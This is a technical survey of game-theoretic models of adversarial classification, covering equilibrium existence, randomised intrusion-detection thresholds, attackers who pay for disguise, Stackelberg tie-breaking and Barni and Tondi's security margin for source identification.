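In practice, classifiers come from restricted families, so mixing can still help. Meunier and colleagues simulated data of the same shape, with one class between two clusters of the other, and drew ten linear classifiers at random. The best mixture did strictly better than the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2.

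### The dispute over pure equilibria

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that their version of the game has no pure equilibrium, whereas Pydi and Jog's theorem from the first section guarantees one in Pydi and Jog's game. Both games have two classes and a hard budget, but Pinot and colleagues also penalise the attacker for moving inputs. The attacker's payoff is the error rate minus λ times a penalty, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved.

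Their proof starts from the attacker's best reply to a fixed classifier. Because the attacker is penalised for moving inputs, it moves only the correctly classified ones within ε of the boundary, and takes them across it or just onto it. This removes all the malicious inputs from the strip just inside the flagged region. The benign inputs there stay, because they were already false alarms. The strip now holds only benign data, so the classifier would do better to stop flagging it. Therefore, no classifier is a best reply to the best attack on it.

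The theorem holds only when the Bayes classifier flags some inputs but not all. If benign inputs outnumber malicious ones everywhere, for example, a classifier that flags nothing and an attacker who moves nothing are best replies to each other, even with the penalty.

In the Gaussian game without the penalty, only some of the equally damaging attacks, such as the uniform shift, leave the threshold optimal after retraining. The penalty rules out the uniform shift because it moves inputs whose classification will not change. The only attacks left are those that make a different threshold optimal. Pinot and colleagues call the equilibrium with the uniform shift trivial and consider an attacker who makes pointless changes without penalty unrealistic.

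| Game | What the classifier may use | What the attacker maximises | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog | Any decision region | Error | Always, in Euclidean space |
| Example of Meunier and colleagues | Two rules | Error | None |
| Pinot and colleagues | Regions bounded by a continuous function | Error minus a charge for moving data | None, unless a constant rule is the Bayes classifier |

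The two theorems also allow different strategies. Pydi and Jog let the attacker split the inputs at one point between several destinations, while Pinot and colleagues require them all to go to the same one. In the Gaussian game, however, the results differ only because of the payoff, since both sets of rules allow the threshold and the uniform shift.

The charge also gives the classifier a reason to mix. With equal priors, ε = 0.5, and a charge of 0.5 for each input moved, the attacker's payoff against a fixed threshold at 0 is 0.234. If the classifier instead uses the threshold 0 with probability 0.6 and the threshold 0.5 with probability 0.4, the attacker's payoff falls to 0.185 and the error rate falls from 0.309 to 0.260. A malicious input just above 0.5 that moved into the strip between the thresholds would escape detection only 40 per cent of the time, which does not cover the charge.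 Benign inputs in the strip, which the fixed threshold always flagged, cause a false alarm only 60 per cent of the time. Pinot and colleagues prove that a mixture of this kind improves on a fixed classifier in general. Their result requires the weight on the original classifier to exceed both λ and 1 − λ, so the guarantee disappears as the charge goes to zero.

### Equilibria that are nearly exact

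A pair of strategies is a δ-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than δ by deviating alone. This notion makes the dispute matter much less, because an arbitrarily small charge destroys the exact equilibrium but leaves an approximate one in place. In the Gaussian game with ε = 0.5, the uniform shift moves every input and incurs a charge of λ. The thrifty attack moves only the 15 per cent of inputs that can flip, causes the same error and incurs a charge of 0.15λ. The attacker gains 0.85λ by switching to it, and the classifier gains nothing by changing its threshold. With λ = 0.01, the equilibrium of the game without a charge is therefore a 0.0085-approximate equilibrium of the game with one.

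Meunier and colleagues prove that if both players may randomise, a δ-approximate equilibrium exists for every positive δ. The loss must lie between zero and some fixed bound, and the loss at any point must be no lower than the limit of the losses at inputs approaching it. The error count meets the second condition if each classifier's score varies continuously with the input and a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. The theorem covers any number of classes and very general families of classifiers, including neural networks. It also implies that moving first does not disadvantage either side, because the lowest worst-case error of a random classifier equals the highest error that an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier.

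The attacker always has an exactly optimal strategy in this setting, but the classifier may not. In the Gaussian game with an 80:20 split and ε = 1, the only robust classifier flags nothing. If the defender may use only finite thresholds, a threshold of b has a worst-case error of 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − Φ(b)), which approaches 0.2 as b grows but never reaches it. A threshold of 3 comes within 0.001 of 0.2. An exact equilibrium exists if the family of classifiers is finite, or if it is compact and the loss varies suitably with the classifier's parameters.

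With finite thresholds, the game in this example has no exact equilibrium, yet an attack designed for unknown classifiers and one tailored to a known classifier both achieve 0.2 in the limit. This also leaves a gap in the reasoning of Pinot and colleagues, who conclude from the absence of a pure equilibrium that the first attack always does strictly worse than the second.

Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for computing a good mixture from a finite list of classifiers. In each round, it finds the best attack on the current mixture, then shifts the weights slightly towards the classifiers that do well against that attack, rather than jumping to the best reply. If it can find the best attack exactly, the best mixture from T rounds with L classifiers is within 2√(L/T) of the optimum, which is 0.028 for two classifiers and 10,000 rounds. Finding the best attack on a mixture is usually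 computationally hard, so in practice the algorithm has to approximate it.

### An intrusion detector with a random threshold

In the two-rule example, a penalty on the attacker changes the classifier's mix. Suppose each push of a benign input to the right reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1. If the classifier still uses each rule half the time, the attacker will always push left. To keep the attacker indifferent, the classifier must use the left rule 45 per cent of the time, so that a push to the left succeeds with probability 0.45 and a push to the right has an expected payoff of 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. The attacker still pushes each way half the time, because the penalty does not affect the classifier's errors.

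*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* finds the same pattern in a general-sum game of intrusion detection. A user is an attacker with probability p and otherwise normal. An attacker chooses a behaviour v, such as how often to hit a server, and earns a reward R(v). A detected attacker loses c_d but keeps the reward. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus c_fa for each false alarm. These payoffs suit malicious apps, which do harm before anyone removes them, but not spam filtering, where a blocked message earns nothing.

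The defender has many possible classifiers, but can do just as well using only those that raise an alarm when the attacker's reward reaches a threshold. At equilibrium, the probability of detection never falls as the reward rises, and the defender can produce any such pattern of probabilities by choosing the threshold at random. A fixed threshold normally wouldn't work, because the attacker could stay just below it.

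Two indifference conditions determine the mixes. The attacker must earn the same payoff, G, from every pattern in use, so

R(v) − c_d × (probability of detection) = G.

The probability of detection therefore rises in proportion to the reward above G. If the possible rewards in order are r₁, r₂ and so on, the threshold at rᵢ gets a weight of (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d, except at the edges of the range. The defender, for its part, must gain nothing by adding a pattern to the flagged set or removing it. Flagging v catches attackers worth c_d each and annoys normal users at a cost of c_fa each. This gives

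attacker's probability of v = ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × (normal users' probability of v).

The attacker copies normal behaviour, scaled up, over the most rewarding patterns. The defender's weights must make the attacker indifferent, so they depend on the attacker's rewards and losses. A defender who knows only the data cannot work out these weights.

In the numerical study, a user can hit a single server up to 100 times. The number of hits by a normal user follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One user in five is an attacker, who gains 1 per hit and loses 120 if detected. The defender loses 140 for a false alarm. With these numbers, the formulas give the attacker a payoff of 23. The defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 hits with probability 1/120, and flags nobody the remaining 36 per cent of the time.

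The study then varied the false-alarm cost. As it rises, the defender moves to higher thresholds, the attacker earns more and the defender earns less. The attacker's payoff rises in steps. According to the formulas, it stays at 23 for any false-alarm cost between about 115 and 159, then rises to 24. At that step, the defender stops using one threshold and moves the 1/120 probability it had placed there to flagging nobody. Between steps, the defender's mix stays the same while the attacker's changes continuously.

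The study also raised the reward per hit. The attacker then hits the server more often. Once the reward is large enough relative to the cost of detection, the attacker always makes the maximum number of hits and always gets caught.

| Reward per hit | Attacker's payoff | Share of attackers who make all 100 hits | Chance of detecting 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23 | almost none | 64% |
| 1.5 | 34.5 | almost none | 96% |
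| 1.7 | 50 | 95% | 100% |

As the payoff parameter rises from 1.5 to 1.7, the attacker goes from imitating busy normal users to attacking at full strength nearly every time. The probability that the defender detects an attack changes by at most 0.08 at any number of hits. Once the defender is certain to detect full-strength attacks, it cannot deter them any further, and they become the attacker's main strategy. A small change in payoffs can therefore greatly change one player's equilibrium strategy while barely affecting the other's.

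In the last experiment, the defender could use a second feature, the share of a user's connections that failed. This raised the defender's payoff as long as the attacker did not know about it. Most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker found out and adapted, but the defender still did better than with one feature.

### When the defender does not know the attacker's payoffs

A defender rarely knows what an attack is worth to the attacker. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) turns the intrusion game into a Bayesian game, in which the attacker has one of several types and the defender knows only how likely each type is. Each type has its own gain from an undetected attack and loss from a detected one. Both can be any function of the pattern v, so the model also covers frauds that earn the attacker nothing when detected.

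The defender's problem reduces to one number per type, a cap Gᵢ on what type i can earn. To hold type i to its cap, the defender must flag v with a probability of at least

(gain if undetected − Gᵢ) / (gain if undetected + loss if detected).

The defender takes the largest of these probabilities over all the types, or zero if none is positive. This satisfies every cap with as few false alarms as possible. The defender balances the attackers' expected earnings against the cost of false alarms to choose the caps. With three types, the defender has three caps to choose, however many features the data have.

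Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method, for a single type, with 284,807 card transactions from September 2013, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. A fraudster earns the amount of the transaction if it goes through and nothing otherwise. Blocking a valid transaction costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. Under the formula, the bank flags a transaction of amount A above the cap G with probability 1 − G/A. At ℓ = 0.006, the cap is near €70, and the bank flags a €700 transaction with probability about 0.9. At ℓ = 0.074, the cap is near €630 and the probability is about 0.1.

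At the optimum, the share of valid transactions above the cap is roughly 0.0017/ℓ. A small change in ℓ therefore moves the cap only slightly if many valid transactions lie near it, but a long way if few do. The same holds for an error in the estimated fraud rate.

Uncertainty about the types affects the defender only through the caps. For a finite set of patterns, the defender's payoff is concave and piecewise linear in the caps, so it always has a maximum at a corner. If that corner is the only optimum, small errors in the defender's beliefs about the types don't change the best caps. Larger errors can make the best caps jump to another corner, as in the steps of the intrusion game. Piecewise linearity also helps the defender learn from data. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of finding exactly optimal caps from a random sample approaches one exponentially fast as the sample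 grows.

### Equilibria that survive every small change

Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, propose a much stricter test than strategy stability. An equilibrium is strategically robust if the same strategies remain an equilibrium in every game sufficiently close to the original. The older notion of an essential equilibrium requires only that every nearby game have some equilibrium close to the original one.

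The definition depends on what "close" means. If two games count as close whenever their payoffs are close, no equilibrium of a continuous game meets the definition, because adding a small but steep ripple to a payoff can give a player a reason to move. Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare the slopes of the payoffs, meaning the rates at which each player's payoff changes with that player's own strategy. This problem does not arise in games with finitely many pure strategies, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the mixing probabilities, so small changes in payoffs produce only small changes in slope.

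They prove that an equilibrium is strategically robust exactly when every permitted move away from it lowers the mover's payoff at a rate of at least some fixed m > 0. Such an equilibrium must sit at a corner of the set of strategies. Anywhere else, a player could move in two opposite directions, and both cannot lower the payoff at a positive rate. (Their equilibria need only be best replies among nearby strategies, which makes no difference when payoffs are linear.)

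Every mixed equilibrium in this section fails the test. A player who mixes is indifferent between the options in the mix, so shifting weight between them does not change that player's payoff. In the two-rule example, a fee of 0.1 moved the classifier's mix from 50 to 45 per cent, and a smaller fee would move it proportionally less. The old pair of strategies is no longer an equilibrium, but there is a new equilibrium close to it. The example therefore has strategy stability under such a fee but not strategic robustness.

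In the intrusion game, slightly raising the penalty for false alarms usually leaves the defender's equilibrium mix unchanged but changes the attacker's, so the original pair of strategies is no longer an equilibrium. A small change can also break a pure equilibrium. In the Gaussian game, the equilibrium threshold is at a smooth minimum of the error, and a small change in the priors moves that minimum.

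The intrusion game does have a robust equilibrium in its extreme case, where each hit earns the attacker more than the penalty of 120 for being detected. The attacker makes all 100 hits, the defender flags only users who do so, and each player strictly loses by any deviation. This equilibrium counts as robust because the definition requires only that a deviation reduce the player's payoff by some positive amount, however small. But normal users practically never make 99 hits, so flagging users with 99 hits as well would reduce the defender's payoff only slightly, and a minute change in payoffs could make it worthwhile.

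Robustness also determines where noisy learning can settle. Lotidis and colleagues study players who add up noisy estimates of their payoff slopes and choose a strategy that fits the total, with a penalty that discourages abrupt changes. With steps of a fixed size, play that starts near a robust equilibrium converges to it with high probability. If the noise affects every direction, play has zero probability of converging to an equilibrium in the interior of the strategy set. The double coin toss is an interior equilibrium when the attacker's only choice is which way to push. A defender and an attacker who learned this way would keep changing their mixes, even though neither could gain by leaving the equilibrium.

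## A classifier facing an attacker who pays for disguise

Unlike the intrusion detector, the classifier in the game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues refits in response to the attack. The attacker also has a reason to limit the disguise, because a disguised item earns less than the original. A small change in the attack can then be a small change in how much less the disguised item earns.

### The attacker's gain

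The attacker picks a transformation T from a permitted set and applies it to every malicious item. The classifier observes the induced distribution and adopts h_T, the rule with the lowest misclassification cost on it. An item that passes earns the attacker a profit g(T, x), which falls as the disguise gets heavier, and a blocked item earns nothing. The attacker's gain is the average profit per malicious item:

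W(T) = ∫ g(T, x) q_T(x) dx, over the inputs x that h_T passes,

where q_T is the density of the malicious class after the transformation. The equilibrium transformation is the T that maximises W. One exists if the permitted set is compact and W is continuous.

The equilibrium classifier has retraining stability by construction. The equilibrium T is the best choice for an attacker who expects the classifier to refit, but it may not be a best response to the final classifier held fixed.

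The main simulation has one attribute. Good items make up 65 per cent of the data and follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 0.64. Bad items have mean 1 and variance 0.36. The attacker multiplies every bad reading by T, so T = 1 means no disguise. A disguised item that passes earns 1 − a × d, where d is the distance it moved, or zero if that is negative. The penalty a runs from 0 to 0.7.

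### What a rising penalty does

Before any attack, the classifier's error is 0.0022. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues plot the equilibria but don't list their values. The game is simple enough to solve numerically from their set-up, and with both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the results are roughly as follows.

| Penalty a | Equilibrium T | Attacker's gain | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
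| 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |

When disguise carries no penalty, the attacker spreads the bad items' readings over those of the good items. The refitted classifier passes items with readings between about 3.5 and 6.7, so it misses 45 per cent of the bad ones.

The gain starts falling at once, but the error barely moves until a is near 0.2 and then drops steeply. This is the bend that the paper reports. For a given T, the refitted classifier and its error do not depend on a, so the penalty affects the error only by changing T. At a = 0 the attacker is already at the T that gets the most items through, and near a maximum a small move changes very little. A light penalty therefore reduces what each item earns, and hardly reduces the number that pass. (The paper describes the gain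 as close to zero from a = 0.2 onwards. That fits 0.3 better than 0.2, where the gain is still 0.13.)

The error changes continuously around the "threshold" penalty, but steeply enough to matter to a defender who has to estimate *a*. A defender who believes the penalty is 0.3 when it is really 0.2 expects an error of 0.09 and gets 0.17. The same mistake between 0 and 0.1 would make almost no difference.

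The simulation also varies the cost of a false alarm, setting it at 1, 2 and 10 times the cost of a miss. A higher cost makes the classifier more lenient, which raises both the attacker's gain and the error. With free disguise, the gain is 0.45, 0.52 and 0.64 for the three costs, and the error is 0.19, 0.20 and 0.23. At a = 0.2, the attacker disguises less against the most lenient classifier than against the one with equal costs (T is just under 3 instead of 3.2) but gains more (0.23 instead of 0.13). So a light disguise at equilibrium does not by itself show that the defender is doing well. For this reason Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues judge a classifier by its own error and costs.

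### Equal gains, different errors

When an attacker pays a price for disguise that the defender does not collect, two attacks that are equally good for the attacker can harm the defender by different amounts, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Suppose a light disguise gets 20 per cent of bad items through, each earning 1 − a, and a heavy one gets 40 per cent through, each earning 1 − 3a. At a = 0.2 both give the attacker 0.16. As a rises past 0.2, the attacker's better choice switches from the heavy disguise to the light one, so the miss rate halves while the attacker's gain changes only slightly.

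Berge's theorem permits such a jump in the best choice. Because the defender's error depends on the attacker's choice, a stable payoff for the attacker does not guarantee a stable error for the defender. The one-attribute game avoids this problem because its best T changes continuously. For games with several equilibria, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest using either the average or the largest of the equilibrium errors. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, a later survey of their work, Kantarcıoğlu and Xi advise running the search several times and examining the defender's best and worst payoffs.

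The classifier can be indifferent too. In one of the 2011 examples, a sign such as a blacklisted address appears in 80 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail. Spam makes up 80 per cent of all mail, and a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. The spammer removes the sign from a share T of the messages that carry it. At equilibrium, T = 19/32, which leaves the sign on 32.5 per cent of spam.

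At exactly that point the filter has two best rules, each with a total loss of 0.60. If it flags only messages with the sign, 0.54 of the loss comes from misses and 0.06 from false alarms. If it blocks all mail, the entire loss comes from false alarms, because every legitimate message is blocked.

| Filter's rule at T = 19/32 | Filter's cost | Error rate | Spammer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag messages with the sign | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
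| Block everything | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

The published equilibrium assumes the first rule. The spammer holds back only because, if T rises any further, blocking everything becomes strictly better for the filter and the spammer earns nothing. If the filter kept flagging the sign and never refitted, the spammer would raise its gain to 1.40 by removing the sign every time. This limit on T also keeps the attack from changing much when the penalty changes. In the paper's simulations, T stays near 19/32 over a wide range of penalties and falls clearly below it only when the penalty is very heavy.

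In a second example, the two classes are normally distributed and coincide at T = 0.6, with equal priors, equal costs and free disguise. At that point, the classifier has an error rate of one half whether it passes everything or blocks everything. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues have it pass everything, which gives the attacker a gain of 1, compared with about 0.68 just above T = 0.6 and 0.32 just below. The error rate does not jump, because the total variation bound requires it to approach one half from both sides.

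### Stackelberg equilibria that depend on a tie

Both examples break the follower's ties in the leader's favour, which gives what game theorists call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a weak one, ties go against the leader. The usual defence of the strong version is that the leader can make its preferred reply strictly best for the follower by shifting its own strategy very slightly. For example, the spammer could remove the sign a little less often than 19/32 and still earn almost 1.19. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in almost all finite games the leader can get arbitrarily close to the strong equilibrium payoff this way.

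Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study the strategy rather than the payoff. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that in almost all finite games the leader's best commitment is unique and either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

Each of the follower's replies is best in some region of the leader's mixed strategies, and within that region the leader's payoff is linear. The leader's maximum payoff therefore lies at a corner of a region. A corner that is not a pure strategy lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two replies. The leader's payoffs under those two replies would be equal only by coincidence.

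In a simple game, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The follower earns 1 for answering top with left or bottom with right, and 0 otherwise. The leader earns 0 for top-left, 4 for top-right, 1 for bottom-left and 2 for bottom-right. The follower goes right if the leader plays top less than half the time, and the leader's payoff rises towards 3 as that share approaches one half. At exactly one half, the leader earns 3 if the follower goes right and 0.5 if the follower goes left. Playing top 49 per cent of the time guarantees the leader 2.98 against a follower who always picks the better response. But the follower then prefers right by only 0.02, and one who overlooks so small a difference may go left, which leaves the leader with 0.51.

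Bulinski and colleagues also show that a mixed optimum with only a small gap between the two outcomes is unlikely if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range. In zero-sum games the gap is always zero, so this instability could not arise in the earlier zero-sum examples. One remedy, in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), is for the leader to plan for the most harmful reply within a set margin of the follower's best.

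### A network defender who counts on a favourable tie

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss such a tie can cause in a network deception game, which is not a classification game. The defender places a decoy on one node of a computer network, choosing the node at random with probabilities that the attacker can see, and the attacker then picks one node to attack. The paper uses a 16-node version built from published software vulnerabilities, in which several nodes are copies of one another, such as primary and backup servers.

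The strong Stackelberg plan makes five nodes equally attractive to the attacker: three servers with one well-known flaw and two gateways with another. An attack on a gateway hurts the defender more, but the plan assumes that an indifferent attacker will choose the target the defender prefers. The defender's expected payoff is −77.55 under that assumption, but it falls to −78.87 against an attacker who considers every target within half a point of the best and picks the one that hurts the defender most.

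Rahman and colleagues then planned for an imperfectly rational attacker, who chooses each target with probability proportional to exp(λ × the attacker's payoff there). The attacker rarely errs when λ is large and picks at random when λ = 0. Whatever λ is, it attacks exactly tied targets with equal probability, so the planner has to count the loss at each of them. The researchers had expected this plan to spread decoys over more nodes, but it mostly covered the same nodes with slightly different probabilities.

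With λ set at 2, the new plan gave a payoff of about −77.8 against most of the attackers who exposed the tie. It beat the Stackelberg plan by up to 1.08 points against the hostile tie-breaker, and also did better when the attacker's errors followed a different statistical pattern from the assumed one. Across 18 simulated attackers, it did better than the Stackelberg plan against twelve, worse against four and roughly the same against two. The losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who concentrate on a single best target, since hedging against a tie doesn't help when the attacker breaks it the way the defender hoped. One type of these attackers picks the best target most of the time and otherwise picks at random. Another picks the best target in the mistaken belief that the decoys are spread evenly.

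These margins are small compared with a loss of 77 points, but they depend on how much the tied targets differ for the defender. When Rahman and colleagues scored the same vulnerabilities with an older version of the industry standard, the Stackelberg plan tied nine targets, and the defender received about −80 instead of the predicted payoff of −63.1.

### Online loans

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues applied their game to loan applications, which they collected from Lending Club's website in February 2010. Applicants can lie, and Lending Club checked some answers more reliably than others. For example, it took credit histories from credit reports but never verified home ownership. The good class consisted of loans that borrowers had repaid or were repaying on time. The bad class consisted of defaulted loans, seriously late loans, and applications removed from the site.

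The researchers themselves altered the data for the removed applications, cutting income to a third, tripling the debt ratio and lowering the credit score. This left 5,850 applications with 15 attributes. They computed the applicants' best lies one attribute at a time, applied them to the bad class and retrained a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the attributes as independent within each class.

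| Scenario | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No lying | 90% |
| Lying is free | about 61% |
| Five credit attributes cost $500 per step to improve | 72% |
| Classifier uses only the better half of the attributes | 71% |

Penalties of $300, $400 and $600 gave results close to those for $500, and the authors conclude that their method is not sensitive to mild variations in the penalty. But this range is narrow, and even $600 is small next to the average loan request of about $8,979, which they used as the reward for a successful lie. In the one-attribute simulation, the results also changed little at low penalties, then changed steeply as the penalty rose further. The 90 per cent starting point is also partly artificial, because altering the removed applications made them easier to recognise as bad.

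### Does equilibrium performance predict long-run success?

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues claim that a classifier's equilibrium performance indicates its eventual success or failure. Their simulations do show that initial performance is a poor guide if the attacker behaves as the model assumes. In one simulation, three attributes have initial errors of 0.16, 0.11 and 0.07, and penalties of 1, 0.45 and 0. At equilibrium the errors are 0.16, 0.13 and 0.23. The third attribute goes from best to worst, and the second ends up best even though it had neither the lowest initial error nor the highest penalty.

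But the forecast can be wrong if the assumed list of attacks leaves out a better one. In the main simulation, the attacker can only multiply readings. Adding 3.6 to every bad reading would work far better, because the disguised class would be so close to the larger good class that the best classifier passes everything. At a = 0.1, this raises the attacker's gain from 0.29 to 0.64 and the error from 0.19 to 0.35. The general framework allows such attacks, but the user has to think of them.

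The game also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, unlike the Bayesian version of the intrusion game. The order of moves makes this assumption less important, because a classifier that refits to observed data can choose its rule without knowing the attacker's costs. It still needs to know them to forecast its future error and to decide which attributes are worth collecting.

A classifier that must commit first is more exposed to small errors about costs. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies people who change their features to obtain a favourable decision. It proves that for any error in the assumed relative costs of changing different features, however small, there is a data distribution on which a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the true ones. This is a worst case,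 and the paper's formula for two normal classes gives a much smaller effect. If each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, misjudging people's movement by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.0005 to the error rate, and misjudging it by one standard deviation adds 0.057. With many features, though, small errors about each can add up to a large one.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defend fixing the type of classifier because retuning a model costs less than replacing it. Yet Kantarcioglu and Xi list switching to another algorithm among the defender's remedies for a poor equilibrium, along with raising penalties and measuring different attributes. A defender who follows this advice changes the game, so the forecast no longer applies. The equilibrium is then more useful for comparing options, for example to decide whether verifying home ownership is worth the trouble, than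 for predicting an error rate years ahead.

Real attackers may not reach the equilibrium. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, concede that human opponents can be unpredictable, and that an equilibrium may not exist or may be too hard to compute. The lending study cannot show whether real attackers reach the equilibrium, because it simulated the lies and did not compare its forecast with later applications.

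*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) used later data to test a model of a game in which the classifier moves first. An earlier model by Brückner and Scheffer relied on assumptions that made the attacker's best reply effectively unique. The 2024 model drops those assumptions and instead assumes the attacker will choose the best reply that hurts the classifier most. It predicted later spam and fake reviews more accurately than the earlier model. This is evidence that accounting for ties among the attacker's best replies helps, but it does not test the 2011 forecasts.

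## Telling two sources apart from long samples under attack

In the games so far, the classifier labeled one input at a time, so wherever the classes overlapped, some error remained even without an attack. Many detectors receive many inputs from the same source. A forensic analyst checking whether a certain camera took a photograph can use every pixel, and an intrusion detector can monitor one user for hours. With enough data, even two similar sources become easy to tell apart, unless an attacker changes the data so much that collecting more no longer helps.

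In *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (2014), Barni and Tondi work out how much change that takes. In their source identification game, a source emits a sequence of n symbols from a finite alphabet. Both sources are memoryless, meaning that each draws its symbols independently from a fixed distribution, P₀ for the benign source and P₁ for the malicious one. The attacker sees a malicious sequence and may alter its symbols. Each alteration adds some distortion, and the average distortion per symbol may not exceed L. Unlike the budget ε, which limits each change, L limits only the average. The defender then decides which source produced the sequence, looking only at how often each symbol occurs.

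### Error exponents and the defender's test

With long sequences, the useful measure is how fast an error probability falls as the sequence length n grows. The probability has exponent E if it shrinks roughly like 2^(−En), or formally if −(1/n) log₂(error probability) tends to E as n grows. With an exponent of 0.1, every ten extra symbols roughly halve the error probability. Barni and Tondi require the false-alarm probability to have an exponent of at least λ. Within that limit, the defender minimises the probability of a miss and the attacker maximises it.

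The best test uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the observed frequencies Q fit a distribution P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/P(a)), summed over the symbols a.

The relative entropy D(Q‖P) is zero only if Q and P are equal. A sequence of n symbols drawn from P has frequencies Q with probability about 2^(−nD(Q‖P)), ignoring factors that grow or shrink only as a power of n.

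If D(Q‖P₀) is below λ, benign sequences have the frequencies Q so often that flagging them would break the false-alarm limit. The defender can flag every Q with D(Q‖P₀) above λ and stay within the limit, because the number of possible Qs grows only as a power of n. So the best rule is to flag a sequence when D(Q‖P₀) is at least λ, apart from a correction that vanishes as n grows. Any other permitted rule flags only some of these sequences, so it misses at least as many malicious ones whatever the attacker does.

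A strategy is dominant if it is best against every opposing strategy. The dominant strategy here depends on neither P₁ nor L, so changing the attacker's allowance does not change it at all, which is the strongest form of strategy stability. It also has retraining stability, because no attack on the malicious source can make another permitted rule better.

### The security margin

Because the defender looks only at frequencies, an attack amounts to a transport plan for the symbols. The attacker's best reply is the plan that minimizes the divergence between the resulting frequencies and P₀, subject to an average transport cost of at most L.

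The earth mover's distance (EMD) generalizes W1 by allowing any transport cost in place of distance. A long malicious sequence almost always has frequencies close to P₁. If the attacker can move P₁ into the region the defender accepts as benign, the miss probability does not fall exponentially as the sequence grows. Otherwise the attacker needs to start from an unusual sequence, and the probability of getting one falls exponentially.

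As the defender lowers λ towards zero, the accepted region shrinks to P₀ alone. Barni and Tondi prove that the miss exponent then approaches

the minimum of D(P‖P₁) over all P with EMD(P, P₀) ≤ L.

This is zero exactly when P₁ is one of those distributions, that is, when EMD(P₁, P₀) ≤ L. They call the critical allowance, EMD(P₁, P₀), the security margin. Both error probabilities can fall exponentially for any L below this margin, but the attacker wins once L reaches it.

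### Below the margin, near it and across it

Suppose 10 per cent of benign symbols and 30 per cent of malicious symbols are ones, the rest are zeros, and each flip counts as 1 unit of distortion. Turning the malicious source into the benign one requires changing at least two-thirds of its ones into zeros, which flips 20 per cent of all symbols, so the margin is 0.2. For L below 0.2, consider a source whose share of ones is 0.1 + L. Its divergence from the malicious source is the best miss exponent.

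The last two columns of the table give results at fixed lengths. The defender flags sequences with more than 13 per cent ones when n is 1,000, and more than 10.3 per cent when n is 100,000. Each threshold gives a false alarm on about one benign sequence in a thousand.

| Allowance L | Best miss exponent | Miss rate, n = 1,000 | Miss rate, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
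| 0.10 | 0.037 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0089 | 9% | almost 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.00035 | 92% | almost 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.21 | 0 | 99.7% | almost 100% |

Well below the margin, a small change in the allowance L has a modest effect. Raising L from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the exponent from 0.037 to 0.030, and the defender can compensate with sequences a quarter longer. Close to the margin, the exponent is proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so raising L from 0.18 to 0.19 cuts the exponent to a quarter and the sequences must be four times as long. When L reaches 0.20, no sequence length is enough.

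The exponent is continuous at the margin, but the limiting miss rate jumps there from 0 to 1. At any fixed length, the miss rate rises gradually, in steps as small as those of the finite samples in the section on hard limits. With 1,000 symbols, it rises from 9 to 92 per cent as L goes from 0.15 to 0.19. With 100,000 symbols, it rises by nearly as much between 0.195 and 0.199. Longer sequences therefore let the defender withstand a larger allowance, but they leave less warning before the defence fails.

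A defender who requires a positive false-alarm exponent λ loses at a smaller L. Keeping the threshold at 13 per cent for every n gives a λ of about 0.007 and moves the jump to L = 0.17.

Barni and Tondi stress that the margin measures security against a deliberate attack, and that random noise of the same size can be harmless. In this example, noise that flipped each symbol with probability 0.2 would raise the malicious source's share of ones from 30 to 38 per cent and make the two sources easier to tell apart.

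### Gaussian sources

For measurements such as sensor readings, a natural cost is the squared change. If both sources are Gaussian, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the margin is

(μ₀ − μ₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)².

The plan that changes the readings least shifts every malicious reading by the difference in means and scales the readings around the mean to match the spread. The same formula holds for any two distributions that differ only in location and scale. Other pairs need an extra term for the difference in shape, but the margin never exceeds (μ₀ − μ₁)² + σ₀² + σ₁². Barni and Tondi extend their theory from finite alphabets to continuous readings by sorting the readings into narrower and narrower bins.

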